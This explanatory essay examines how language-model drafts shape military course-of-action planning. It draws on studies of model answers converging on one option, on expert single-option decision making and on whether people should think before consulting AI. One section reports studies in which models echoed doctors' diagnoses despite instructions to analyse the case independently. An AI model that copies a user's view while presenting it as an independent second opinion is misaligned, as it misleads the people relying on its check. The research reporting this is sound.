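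Models could also make throwaway COAs harder to recognize. In one study that Fallesen reviewed, 9 of 23 COAs were incomplete, most often because they didn't consider how the enemy would react or whether the plan would accomplish the mission. A commander may see a gap like that as a sign that the staff never took the COA seriously. A model can fill the gap in seconds with a confident paragraph, which may improve the plan or may only make a throwaway COA look as finished as the favored one.

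### When 231 of 240 AI runs chose the same strategy

The best evidence that models converge on one option in a military setting comes from *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School project on how to buy a missile. It used the case of the Joint Common Missile, which was meant for three kinds of helicopter and a fighter jet. The program manager could develop all of the missile's features at once or in two or three stages.

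In an earlier study, 31 officers and civilians from the defense acquisition workforce read the case and chose a strategy. Last gave the same case and questions to eight models, 30 times each, each time in a new chat.

| Respondents | All at once | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 people | 7 (23%) | 13 (42%) | 11 (35%) |
| 240 AI runs | 231 (96%) | 9 (4%) | 0 |

Seven of the models chose to develop everything at once in all 30 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced all nine exceptions.

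Last measured the variety of the answers with Shannon entropy, which shows how evenly a group spreads its choices over the available options. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares choosing each option, then:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃)

Entropy is zero bits when everyone chooses the same option. With three options, it is highest when a third of the group chooses each, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. For the 31 people, the shares are 0.226, 0.419 and 0.355:

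*H* = 0.485 + 0.526 + 0.530 = 1.54 bits

The entropy of the people's choices is 97% of the maximum. For all the AI runs together, the entropy is 0.23 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular options that would produce the same variety, which is about 2.9 for the people and 1.2 for the models.

The result is another sign that asking one model three times may not produce three different answers. But each person and each AI run chose only one strategy, so the result doesn't show that any individual considered more options than a model. It also doesn't show what would have happened if Last had asked a model to argue for each strategy in turn.

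Uniform answers aren't necessarily wrong. If developing everything at once had been clearly best, a good adviser would have recommended it every time. It probably wasn't, since the military services approved that strategy for the real missile and canceled the program six months later, while a successor developed in stages succeeded. But one program isn't enough to establish which strategy was best, and none of the 31 people proposed the combination of features that the successor used.

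The comparison is also somewhat biased against the models. The people discussed the benefits of developing weapons in stages before they answered, and 77% of them then chose that approach. A group that hadn't had that discussion might have answered more like the models.

The models' choices of cost and schedule are more relevant to the habit of favoring one course of action. The case included the program's draft figures of 48 months for development and $108,000 to $120,000 per missile, along with an independent estimate of 72 to 144 months and $153,000 per missile. Seven models chose the program's schedule and cost in every run, while about half of the people chose its schedule.

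Last classifies this as anchoring because the program's figures came first. But Last also suggests that the models gave too much weight to the conclusion that most of the information supported. The requirements, the budget and the draft schedule were consistent with one another, and only one estimate contradicted them.

A planning staff's documents may be just as one-sided. Suppose the commander's guidance, the operations officer's notes and the briefing slides all discuss the bridge, while the low banks appear in one line of a terrain annex. A model that reads all this may recommend the bridge because the staff already prefers it. The staff could then mistake its own preference for independent support.

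Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again the exception. When it chose to develop everything at once, it used the independent schedule in 15 of 21 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from the same company, never did. The tendency therefore varies between models, and a more capable model isn't necessarily less prone to it. Newer models have come out since, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

### Cheap plans that nobody has to defend

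One argument for language models is that they make alternatives faster to develop. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, points out that a staff can usually evaluate only two or three courses of action (COAs), and argues that COA-GPT, the Army's experimental planning system, could generate dozens with different maneuvers, axes and risks. A staff would have less reason to write throwaway alternatives if it could produce serious ones in a minute.

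A machine's plan may also be easier to reject. An officer who has worked on a COA for three hours may defend it out of pride, and a junior officer may not want to criticize a plan that the operations officer wrote. A plan that a model wrote a minute ago may avoid both problems. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and the War College player who defended Donovan's plan shows that people can become attached to a machine's proposal too.

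The best account of a staff making good use of easily generated alternatives comes from US Forces Japan. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, describes how planners there used language models to work on a long-term campaign plan. The headquarters combines military readiness with alliance management, policy and diplomacy, and the planners wanted a clear statement of its roles and missions.

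The models kept producing frames, or ways of organizing the whole mission, that looked sound. Each failed in a different place, usually because it subordinated one of the command's roles to another. New frames took so little effort to produce that the planners could generate several, see where each failed and ask why. They eventually recommended that the commander stop looking for a single frame and accept three roles, each with its own missions.

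In this account, the staff used the failures to find out what was wrong with the question, rather than settling on the model's first answer or picking the best one from a list. Denzel adds that producing many competent frames exposed plans that only appeared to differ, which would help with the look-alike COA.

In the same article, Denzel reports seeing staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision. A model can easily write a balanced plan that gives every objective some attention, but the plan may hide that nobody has decided which objective matters most. Because models produce drafts so quickly, a staff can also brief one before anyone has made that decision. Denzel wants staffs to show the commander both the AI-generated frames and where each one fails.

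Denzel was one of the planners, and no similar staff worked without AI for comparison. The planners were also comparing broad descriptions of a headquarters' purpose, not tactical COAs. US Forces Japan could keep three roles at once, but the river brigade can't send the same six companies to both the bridge and the low banks, so its commander has to choose. A frame that "breaks" in discussion is also easier to identify than an attack that would fail on the ground.

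Still, the brigade could use the method. It might ask for a plan that depends on surprise, one that depends on firepower and one that avoids the bridge, then look for the assumption that would ruin each. If the surprise plan needs a moonless night and the moon will be nearly full, the staff can drop it in five minutes instead of discovering the problem in a two-hour wargame.

Brender argues that serious COAs the commander doesn't choose should become branch plans, for use if circumstances change, or deception plans. If the brigade crosses downstream, a workable plan for assaulting the bridge would make its diversion there more convincing. Staffs often lose such ideas. Fallesen cites an exercise in which the staffs discussed many concepts but had no systematic way to record them. A model could record each plan and why it was rejected, so that the staff could reconsider crossing at the low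 banks once the engineers had repaired the floating bridge.

### Do the generators insist on different plans?

Software that produces several courses of action helps only if the options differ in ways that matter. The published designs encourage such differences but do little to enforce them.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the original version of the Army's system, which ran on GPT-4 models. Its instructions called for as many COAs as the commander wanted, and a template required an explanation of why each one was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. The system did not check whether these explanations were true, so a model could write that two assaults at the same bridge differed significantly, and both would go to the commander.

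The experiments didn't test whether the system could offer a good set of plans to choose from. In a version of the video game *StarCraft II*, the system had to move a force across a river with four bridges and seize an objective on the far side. The prompt asked for a single course of action (COA) and told the model to cross by multiple bridges. The researchers repeated this until they had five COAs for each version of the system, then simulated each COA ten times. The score added points for getting units across and destroying enemies, and subtracted points for retreats and losses.

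The researchers also gave every COA the same two rounds of human feedback. The first was to attack the enemy's aviation with both aviation units, and the second was to send a scout to one bridge and most of the other units toward the enemy artillery. The average score rose, and the scores varied less. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation in scores mainly to differences between the COAs, so the feedback probably made the plans more alike. One would expect the same result when an officer with a firm idea edits several drafts in turn. Each draft gets better by the officer's standards, but the commander has fewer real alternatives.

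Ranking COAs by score could narrow the choice further. Gallitelli objects that COA-GPT's measures would favor a plan that kills the most enemies over one that goes around them. If software generated dozens of COAs and showed a staff only the three highest-scoring ones, all three might be frontal attacks. Without results on plan quality from the July 2026 trial, it isn't clear how well the current version avoids this problem.

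A newer research design rewards difference directly. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, built a test in which five simulated specialists, such as a maneuver planner and a logistics planner, each propose a COA. Other programs play the enemy's responses. The score for each COA is:

0.45 × quality + 0.25 × fit with doctrine + 0.10 × difference from the other COAs − 0.20 × pressure from the enemy's best response

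The weight on difference is small. If each measure runs from 0 to 1 and everything else is equal, a completely different plan scores 0.10 higher than an exact copy. The copy would still outrank it if its quality score were 0.23 higher. The procedure also sets no minimum difference and ends by selecting one COA, so it doesn't guarantee that a commander would see a real alternative.

The test does show why weeding out plans matters. When the researchers sampled eight enemy plans at a time, only about two on average were worth keeping, meaning that no other plan was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. But the scenarios were artificial, and the plans in the published results were randomly sampled, not generated by a language model.

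A stricter generator could reject any COA with the same main effort, axis and phasing as an earlier one. To keep COAs distinct by hand, Brender starts from the risks to the mission and lists several ways to counter each. If the risk is that the enemy will blow up a bridge, the staff could cut the wires to the explosives first, cross somewhere else or trick the enemy into waiting too long. Each counter leads to a different plan. A model could develop all three, but the staff should check that the bridge still plays a different role in each.

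### Which effect should dominate?

The effect depends largely on what the staff would have done without the model. If the staff would have developed only one COA anyway, as the division in Fallesen's review did in three of its seven planning cycles, there are few alternatives for the model to displace, and the main danger is that its plan will be worse than the one it replaces. A staff that normally develops two serious COAs may lose one of them if it stops after seeing a polished draft from the model.

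Models should help most when the staff has time to test the COAs they generate. With 48 hours, the river brigade can use the time saved on drafting to look for a second kind of plan and wargame it properly. With only 12 hours, the staff could barely test two extra COAs and would probably choose whichever COA it already liked.

The commander's behavior may matter even more, because a model can't remove the staff's incentive to guess what the commander wants. If the commander has praised the bridge plan and expects to see three COAs, the staff can easily use a model to produce two throwaways. The staff could also use it to draft a plan that works without the bridge in about a minute, so if the commander asks for one, lack of time is no longer a reason not to write it.

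## If experts often plan from one option, may a staff plan from the model's one option?

Staffs write throwaway COAs because doctrine calls for alternatives. Some psychologists think it shouldn't, because experienced people usually consider one option at a time and do well. If they are right, a staff that improves a single draft from a model may just be working the way experts do.

The best-known evidence comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist who began studying firefighters in the 1980s. The first fire chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," and said he just followed protocol, according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

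### How fire commanders choose

Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders could make good decisions with no time to compare options. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that the commanders usually came up with one option and needed no other. The researchers had expected them to weigh up two.

Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, which Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, sets out in a chapter on rapid decision making. In this model, recognizing a situation as typical supplies four things. Suppose a commander arrives at a house and recognizes an ordinary kitchen fire:

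- Cues: the commander knows what to watch, such as the color of the smoke and where it comes out.
- Expectancies: a minute of water should knock the flames down.
- Goals: get everyone out and keep the fire from reaching the attic.
- A typical action: take a hose in through the front door.

The model has three variants. In the simplest, the commander recognizes the fire and acts. In another, the commander has to work out what is going on. For example, if what looks like a kitchen fire comes straight back after a minute of water and the living room is strangely hot, the commander might guess that it started in the basement and order the crew out before the floor gives way.

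In the remaining variant, the situation is clear but the commander isn't sure the action will work, and tests it by mental simulation, imagining it step by step in the current situation. If the action works in imagination, the commander carries it out. If it has a flaw, such as a ladder that would touch a power line, the commander tries to fix it, and turns to the next most plausible option only if that fails.

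A commander who works this way stops at the first plan that seems good enough, without asking whether a better one exists. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers in this tradition rarely have a measure of the best possible decision, so they usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and a history of success. The field studies therefore describe how respected commanders decide, but can't show how often a second option would have saved more of the building.

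### Are first options good?

Researchers can measure this in chess because strong players and computers can rate every move. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, found that skilled players' first ideas were usually good moves. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, studied handball, where players have to come up with their own options. Skilled players who dropped their first idea for a later one tended to make a worse choice. Johnson and Raab called the strategy of picking the first option "take the first".

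Later chess studies suggest that the strategy depends on skill. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), Medvegy, Raab and colleagues tested 34 players, including grandmasters. The players thought of about three moves per position, and the quality fell with each successive move. Time pressure made most players' moves worse, but not those of the very best.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 players who were weaker on average, though most were far from beginners. Each had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others and four minutes to settle on the best. This time, first moves were not significantly better than later ones. Players kept their first move 37% of the time, which Raab and colleagues count as taking the first. But someone picking at random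 from three moves would keep the first 33% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the players trusted it.

Players also kept their first move more often when the position called for long-term planning (47% of cases) than when it called for exact calculation (28%). A COA involves both. Choosing between the bridge and the low banks is more like long-term planning, while getting six companies over a floating bridge before the enemy reserve arrives takes calculation.

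A first idea can be good without being the best, so none of this conflicts with the finding that chess experts saw smothered mate and missed the shorter win.

### A planning method built on one COA

In *Strategies of decision making*, Klein (1989) told military readers that they relied too much on analytical methods and that a recognitional model would suit most combat situations. Ten years later, John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, helped Klein turn the idea into a procedure based on watching Army, Navy and Marine headquarters at work (Schmitt and Klein, 1999, *A Recognitional Planning Model*).

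In the recognitional planning model (RPM), the commander thinks of a COA while still working out what the mission requires. At the river, the commander might look at the map with a few trusted officers and decide within half an hour to cross downstream at night. The staff then checks whether there are enough boats, gives each battalion a task and wargames the plan. Since there is only one COA, the staff can start writing the order almost at once.

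The RPM also changes the wargame. The brigade has time for two wargames of three turns each. Under the MDMP, it would use them to test two COAs against the most likely enemy action. Under the RPM, it could test the downstream crossing twice, first against an enemy who sends the reserve and then against one who blows up the bridge and shells the boats.

Under the RPM, if a staff officer thinks of a better plan along the way, the commander can switch to it or have the staff develop both. Schmitt and Klein argue that this is a more meaningful choice than the usual comparison with two filler options, because the new plan has to be better than one the staff has been improving all day.

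They make the commander responsible for the idea because the commander is usually the most experienced person present. In a 1996 study of a regimental command post, the commander produced better options than the staff in a fraction of the time. They also describe four officers in a division headquarters who wrote a revised order in 35 minutes from a single course of action.

The researchers never saw a wargame invalidate a COA, and they think this is because flawed plans fail earlier, when the staff works out the details. It could also mean that staffs are reluctant to abandon a plan after hours of work on it. Either way, a staff shouldn't count on the wargame to eliminate a poor draft.

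### What happened when staffs tried it

The Army's battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tested the RPM for two weeks in 2003. It assembled a brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving officers, trained them for two days and had them use the method for five days. The staff planned and fought three rounds of offensive operations in a scenario set around the Caspian Sea, then spent a day planning a stability mission.

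The participants estimated that the RPM took at least 30% less time than the MDMP. When a new order forced drastic changes, they didn't cling to the old plan, which is some evidence against the fear that an early choice locks a staff in. But they noticed that they tended to rush through mission analysis to get to the COA. No second staff used the MDMP for comparison, the published findings are mostly participants' opinions, and the RPM's developers wrote them up.

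Better evidence comes from Sweden, where Peter Thunholm, an army officer and psychologist, had found the planning methods he was trained in difficult to apply in practice, according to Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021). The Swedish army's method had 21 steps before the staff wrote any orders, and it required three fairly detailed COAs. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (*A step toward a prescriptive model for military tactical decision making*), Thunholm (2000) built a replacement, Planning Under Time-pressure (PUT), on the RPM and adapted it to guard against common biases.

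*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) reports two experiments that compared the model (PUT) with the traditional planning method. Planning was significantly faster with PUT in both experiments, and the plans were on average equally good in one and better in the other. Division-level planning groups were about 20% faster with PUT, and their plans were somewhat bolder and less tied to doctrinal templates. Officers also rated PUT much higher for realistic conditions (5.1 versus 2.7).

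About 90% of the officers in these experiments committed to a COA before the decision step in their method. This suggests that asking people to compare COAs doesn't stop them from settling on one first.

In Thunholm's two experiments, Swedish officers who developed one plan in detail did at least as well as those who developed three. These results challenge an assumption behind much of the worry about AI drafts, that a staff loses something valuable when it doesn't develop three COAs. But Thunholm was testing his own method, and two experiments can't settle how armies should plan.

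In the full version of PUT, however, officers sketch several rough concepts before they develop one into a plan. Only the quick version skips this step. The Swedish results are therefore better evidence against writing three detailed plans than against sketching several concepts first.

An Australian trial in 2001 adds a reason for caution. Two military and three civilian teams planned under time limits and then fought a computer wargame. In *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams*, Kardos and Chapman concluded that the teams' behavior was closer to the RPM than to the official planning method. Most of the teams were civilian, so people short of time may plan this way whether or not they have the experience that makes it work.

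### From experts to machines

Someone who wants a staff to work from a single AI draft could put the case like this:

1. Experts' first options are usually workable.
2. They are workable because experience has taught the experts real regularities.
3. A model's first draft is a first option in the same sense.
4. So one draft is enough.

Evidence from chess and handball supports the claim that very good players' first options tend to be workable, though not necessarily the best. It is less clear that officers have learned the patterns they would need to do the same, or that a model's draft resembles an expert's first idea.

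### Can a commander learn what works?

Kahneman, known for documenting errors of judgment, and Klein, known for documenting skill, expected to disagree about when to trust intuition. They ended up agreeing on two conditions: the environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person has to have had a good opportunity to learn them.

Both conditions held for the nurses in a study of newborn intensive care. They could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, because infections produce early signs and the nurses had seen many sick babies. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the condition of regularity. In a large study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

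Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue but didn't wash between patients, which spread the disease and made the predictions come true. A commander who keeps beating the same opposing force at a training center could have a milder form of this problem, mistaking that force's habits for the nature of war.

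Many professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise in test pilots and photo interpreters, but poor performance in stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. A brigade staff does both kinds of task. An engineer officer can learn how long a floating bridge takes to build, because water and steel behave consistently and the result is visible within hours. Nobody gets comparable practice at predicting when an enemy commander will blow up a bridge, and that commander is trying to hide the signs.

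Thunholm (2000) argues that we have no general knowledge of what makes one battalion defeat another, only speculative theories. Careful analysis would need the same missing knowledge, so he doesn't conclude that officers should distrust intuition and compare more options. He would rather have an acceptable plan quickly than one that looks better on paper but arrives too late.

That is a fair criticism of the decision matrix. If the staff can't predict casualties, a casualty score of one or two doesn't help. But uncertainty is also a reason to have plans that fail in different ways, as the bridge assault and the downstream crossing do.

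### Is a model's draft a first option?

The comparison between the expert and the model is stronger than it sounds in one respect. Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory, and that supplies the answer. A language model does something similar when it continues an order with a likely plan, and its training data describe far more river crossings than any commander has seen.

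The model may not have learned under the right conditions. Histories and manuals describe many battles, but they rarely record what would have happened if the commander had chosen differently. Developers can also train models by trial and error on tasks that software can score, so a model could practice thousands of crossings in a simulator. It would get plenty of feedback, but about the simulator rather than real combat. For example, if the simulated enemy never blows up a bridge, the model will learn to plan as if bridges always survive.

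Kahneman and Klein advise people to judge anyone's intuition by how regular the environment is and how good a chance the person has had to learn it. The same test works for software. The best tool in the Air Force's September 2025 trial did well on the problems there, so an operator had some reason to trust its first answer to a similar problem. There is less reason to trust the first answer of a general model with no record in river crossings, even if the answer is well written.

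Even when a draft is as good as an expert's first idea, the officer who receives it gets mainly the typical action, while the fire commander also has the recognition that produced the plan. The table shows what that difference could mean at the bridge.

| | Commander who recognized the situation | Commander who received the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Watches the enemy's guns and the engineers under the bridge | Watches whatever the draft mentions |
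| Expectancies | Heavy shelling within ten minutes of the assault | Perhaps a timetable for friendly units |
| Goals | Get the division across, with or without this bridge | Seize the bridge |
| Typical action | Assault with six companies | Assault with six companies |

Suppose the assault begins and the enemy's guns stay silent. A commander who expected shelling will be puzzled and may suspect that the defenders are pulling back to blow up the bridge. One who expected nothing in particular may take the silence as good news and send more troops onto the bridge.

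Schmitt and Klein saw a similar loss when one group planned and another carried out the plan. Much of the planners' understanding disappeared at each handoff, and the people running the operation often ignored the documents they received because they didn't know the reasoning behind them. A staff that starts from a model's draft is also taking over a plan it didn't develop.

One remedy is to ask the model what the staff should expect to see and which signs would mean the plan is failing. This should help, and the wargame's decision points serve a similar purpose. But experts can't always put into words what they expect to see. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they spotted infections. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses described some signs that weren't in the medical literature. A model trained only on that literature wouldn't have learned those signs.

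In 1999, Schmitt and Klein thought that software should help with the details and paperwork but not come up with the COA. They expected a procedure to produce sterile concepts. That prediction may not hold for today's models, which write much better plans than the software of that time, but their point about lost understanding doesn't depend on the quality of the plan.

A well-written draft can also hide the loss. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is, and a model's plan usually fits together very well. The officers who used PUT also felt more confident in their decisions, but the method's speed and the quality of the plans are better reasons to like it.

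### Can the commander simulate the plan and reject it?

The best argument for planning from the AI's single draft is that it doesn't matter who thought of the plan. In the RPD model, an idea comes to mind automatically, but testing it is a separate, deliberate step. An experienced commander can therefore test an AI's idea just as well as one of their own, and reject it if it fails.

Judging an idea can also take less skill than coming up with it. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find themselves but could recognize as sound once someone led them through the moves. A good model might likewise propose a crossing that a brigade commander would never have thought of but can see will work.

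Mentally simulating a single plan works only if the commander knows enough to imagine it going wrong. For the assault, that means picturing the first company reaching the bridge at 0400 and asking what the enemy does at 0405, how long the engineers need to find the explosives, and where the second company waits in the meantime. Someone who has never seen such an attack may imagine it going smoothly, much as the draft describes. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose experience of other fires hadn't prepared them for a fire in a skyscraper where the steel supports had lost their heat shielding.

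*The 7-Step Model*, an Army monograph, points out that the Army promotes officers into unfamiliar jobs and may send them against an unknown enemy with unfamiliar tactics. It therefore recommends that junior leaders keep learning the full seven-step process, while the Army also adopts the RPM for those with enough experience. The same division by experience makes sense for AI drafts.

Testing also takes time. The Swedish Defence Research Agency built a language model tool for officers who plan with PUT and tried it in two studies with 71 participants. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *AI can support military planning*, the tool was useful for searching and summarizing orders and manuals, and several participants liked it as a sounding board. But many felt checking its answers took too long, and it handled maps poorly. A commander can hardly simulate a river crossing without a map, so the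 officers would have had to do that part themselves. Newer tools may handle maps better.

A commander who rejects the draft needs another plan. The fire commander turns to the next most plausible option, which comes from the same experience as the first. A commander who has planned many river crossings can do this too. A less experienced one will probably go back to the model, or revise the assault at the bridge because it is the only plan available.

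Finally, simulating one plan can't show whether another would work better. The fire commander accepts the risk of missing a better plan because the house is burning down. With 12 hours until the attack, the brigade commander is in much the same position, and could reasonably take a sound draft, test it thoroughly and carry it out. With 48 hours, the staff has time to sketch another way across before committing to a plan.

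The staff at Fort Leavenworth made their testing more demanding with a premortem, in which planners assume that the plan has failed and explain why. The premortem was optional in the RPM, but the staff insisted on it in every round and kept moving it earlier. A staff could also run one on a model's draft before anyone starts to improve it. An officer who has to explain how the assault failed will probably think of the explosives under the bridge, and may then ask where else the brigade could cross.

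## Does it help to think before consulting the model?

A staff with 48 hours to plan a river crossing has time to sketch its own plan and read a model's draft, so it has to decide which to do first. Officers can read the draft before recording anything (AI-first) or write down their own view before reading it (human-first).

The main argument for thinking before consulting the model is that an engineer who has already sketched a crossing at the low banks can't overlook that site because the model's draft focuses on the bridge. The sketch also records the engineer's first judgment, so the staff can see how much the draft changed it and ask whether the draft justified the change.

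Agreement between the officers and the model is also better evidence when they work separately. If both choose the bridge without seeing each other's work, that is some evidence for the bridge, but officers who read the model's draft first may only be repeating it.

### What people read first

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if online shoppers read an AI summary of customer reviews before or after reading actual reviews. In the experiment, 278 people judged four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as purchases for a friend. They read a product description, then either the AI summary or four reviews, and then the other. The researchers made each summary and set of reviews clearly positive or clearly negative, so the two sometimes conflicted.

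People rated the product after each step. On a five-point scale, the AI summary moved their opinion in its direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews moved people about equally in either position. This suggests that people's lack of information at the start doesn't fully explain why the summary had more influence when it came first. If it did, the reviews would also have had more influence when they came first.

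People also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake only about 5% of the time. Officers who say they barely used a draft may be equally wrong, so it helps to have a written record of what they thought before they saw it.

A dog leash has no correct rating, so the experiment can't show which order led to better judgments. But it suggests that an intelligence officer should read the reports on the river before a model's summary of them.

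### Writing ideas down before asking

In another experiment, Qin, Yang and colleagues (*Timing Matters*, 2025) asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, such as the claim that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the rest had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

| | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
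| Average number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas (higher means more) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Feeling of ownership, out of 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Time taken | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

The difference in the number of ideas could be due to chance, and neither group's ideas were significantly more varied. The lower overlap partly results from the design, since people couldn't have copied the AI in ideas they wrote before seeing its suggestions. But that is also the reason to write ideas first, and people still had those ideas when they saw the AI's suggestions.

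It also matters whether staff officers write alone or talk first. Kohn and Smith's students did better when they worked alone and pooled their lists. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) mentions two familiar problems with open discussion: people have to wait while others speak, and they hold back ideas for fear of being judged. Both problems affect a junior engineer discussing options with a colonel who favors the bridge.

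Govers and colleagues also ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible harms and benefits of AI products, with or without AI help. AI help improved the results for a chatbot companion but not for a system that allocates kidneys to patients, where the task takes more specialist knowledge. They recommend that in the early stages, an AI give only hints, and only when a team gets stuck. Planning a river crossing also takes specialist knowledge, though current models have more of it than those in older experiments.

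### Doctors who answered first

The best direct test of the two orders among professionals is a trial of 70 US doctors, published in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

In the AI-first group, 27 doctors read the AI's possible diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered with ordinary references such as PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written. For either group, the AI could also produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticized each one.

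| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, since Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of ten points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is harder to attribute to chance. Choosing next steps is the part of these cases most like choosing a COA.

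This result counts against recommending human-first. It would make sense if the AI was better at diagnosis than the doctors, because following a better adviser usually improves a doctor's accuracy. Unlike Qazi and colleagues, the researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the scores don't show which order protects doctors better when the AI is wrong.

The 75% baseline also comes from the AI-second group's own first answers. Some of that group's improvement may therefore have come from taking a second look, which a doctor can do without AI.

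### When the model copies the doctor

The AI-second group may also have done worse because the AI had seen the doctors' answers. It was instructed to analyze the case before considering those answers, but its responses suggest that it often didn't.

Everett and colleagues checked 58 of the AI's responses. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given that doctor's answers, and 3% of the time when it had been given only the case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers decided on this check after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and the responses covered only two of the six patients, so the exact percentages are unreliable, although the gap for diagnoses is very large.

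Thinking first protects people from being influenced by the model, but if they tell the model their view, that view can influence the model's answer. A doctor who states an opinion before asking the model for a second one may therefore just get the first one back.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this on more models in a follow-up, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for 21 versions in all. Each version analyzed every case first without a doctor's input, then again with a doctor's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis.

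When the attached reasoning came from an expert, the share of responses that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20 percentage points. The expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so the model could copy it. When the attached reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the share fell by about 5 points on average. It fell by 30 points for GPT-4o and barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it fell by 10 points with reasoning turned off but only 2 to 4 points at higher reasoning settings.

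Current models may therefore copy less than the GPT-4 version in the trial. Lopez and colleagues also found that when they told a model that the doctor was uncertain, it regained the accuracy it had lost to misleading reasoning and still benefited from expert reasoning. An officer who has to show the model a sketch could label the sketch as a rough guess.

Even moderate copying makes agreement less informative. Suppose a staff and a model each pick the better of two crossing sites 70% of the time.

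| How the model works | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 58% | 84% |
| Copies the staff half the time | 79% | 75% |
| Always copies the staff | 100% | 70% |

In the top row, the staff and the model are both right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they are right in 49 of every 58 cases where they agree. As the model copies the staff more, it confirms their choice more often, but each confirmation is weaker evidence that the choice is right.

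This problem is easier to fix for a model than for a person, because an officer can't undo having read a draft. Anyone can open a new chat that contains the division's order and the terrain data but not the staff's sketches. The officers and the model can then work without seeing each other's answers, and the officers can compare them afterward.

The medical results give some support to this arrangement, but the trial did not test it, because the doctors in one group had seen the AI's answers and the AI in the other group had seen the doctors' answers.

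### Ask before choosing

Thinking before consulting the model can go wrong if the staff waits too long to consult it. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 148 teams of three students in China. Each team had 40 minutes to invent a product that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teams spent 15 minutes generating ideas, 15 choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 on a final review. Experts then rated their proposals.

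| When the team could use the AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.39 |
| Only while choosing | 4.52 |
| Only while generating ideas | 4.88 |
| Throughout | 4.87 |

Fifteen minutes with the AI helped teams that were still collecting ideas but made no detectable difference for teams that had moved on to choosing among them. Teams with early access had about 20 written ideas to choose from, compared with four for teams without AI.

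The teams that got the AI late followed a kind of human-first procedure. They spent 15 minutes writing down their own ideas, then abandoned most of them. Only 11% of their early ideas ended up in their submissions, compared with 32% for teams that never had AI. Some of the AI's text also went into submissions without ever appearing in the team's chat, so the other members may not have considered it beforehand.

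Writing an idea down therefore doesn't keep people from dropping it unless they have to go back to it. Similarly, the organizers discouraged the War College team from using Donovan at first, but the team still anchored on the recommendation once the rules loosened. Delaying use of the model doesn't help much if people never compare its plan with their own.

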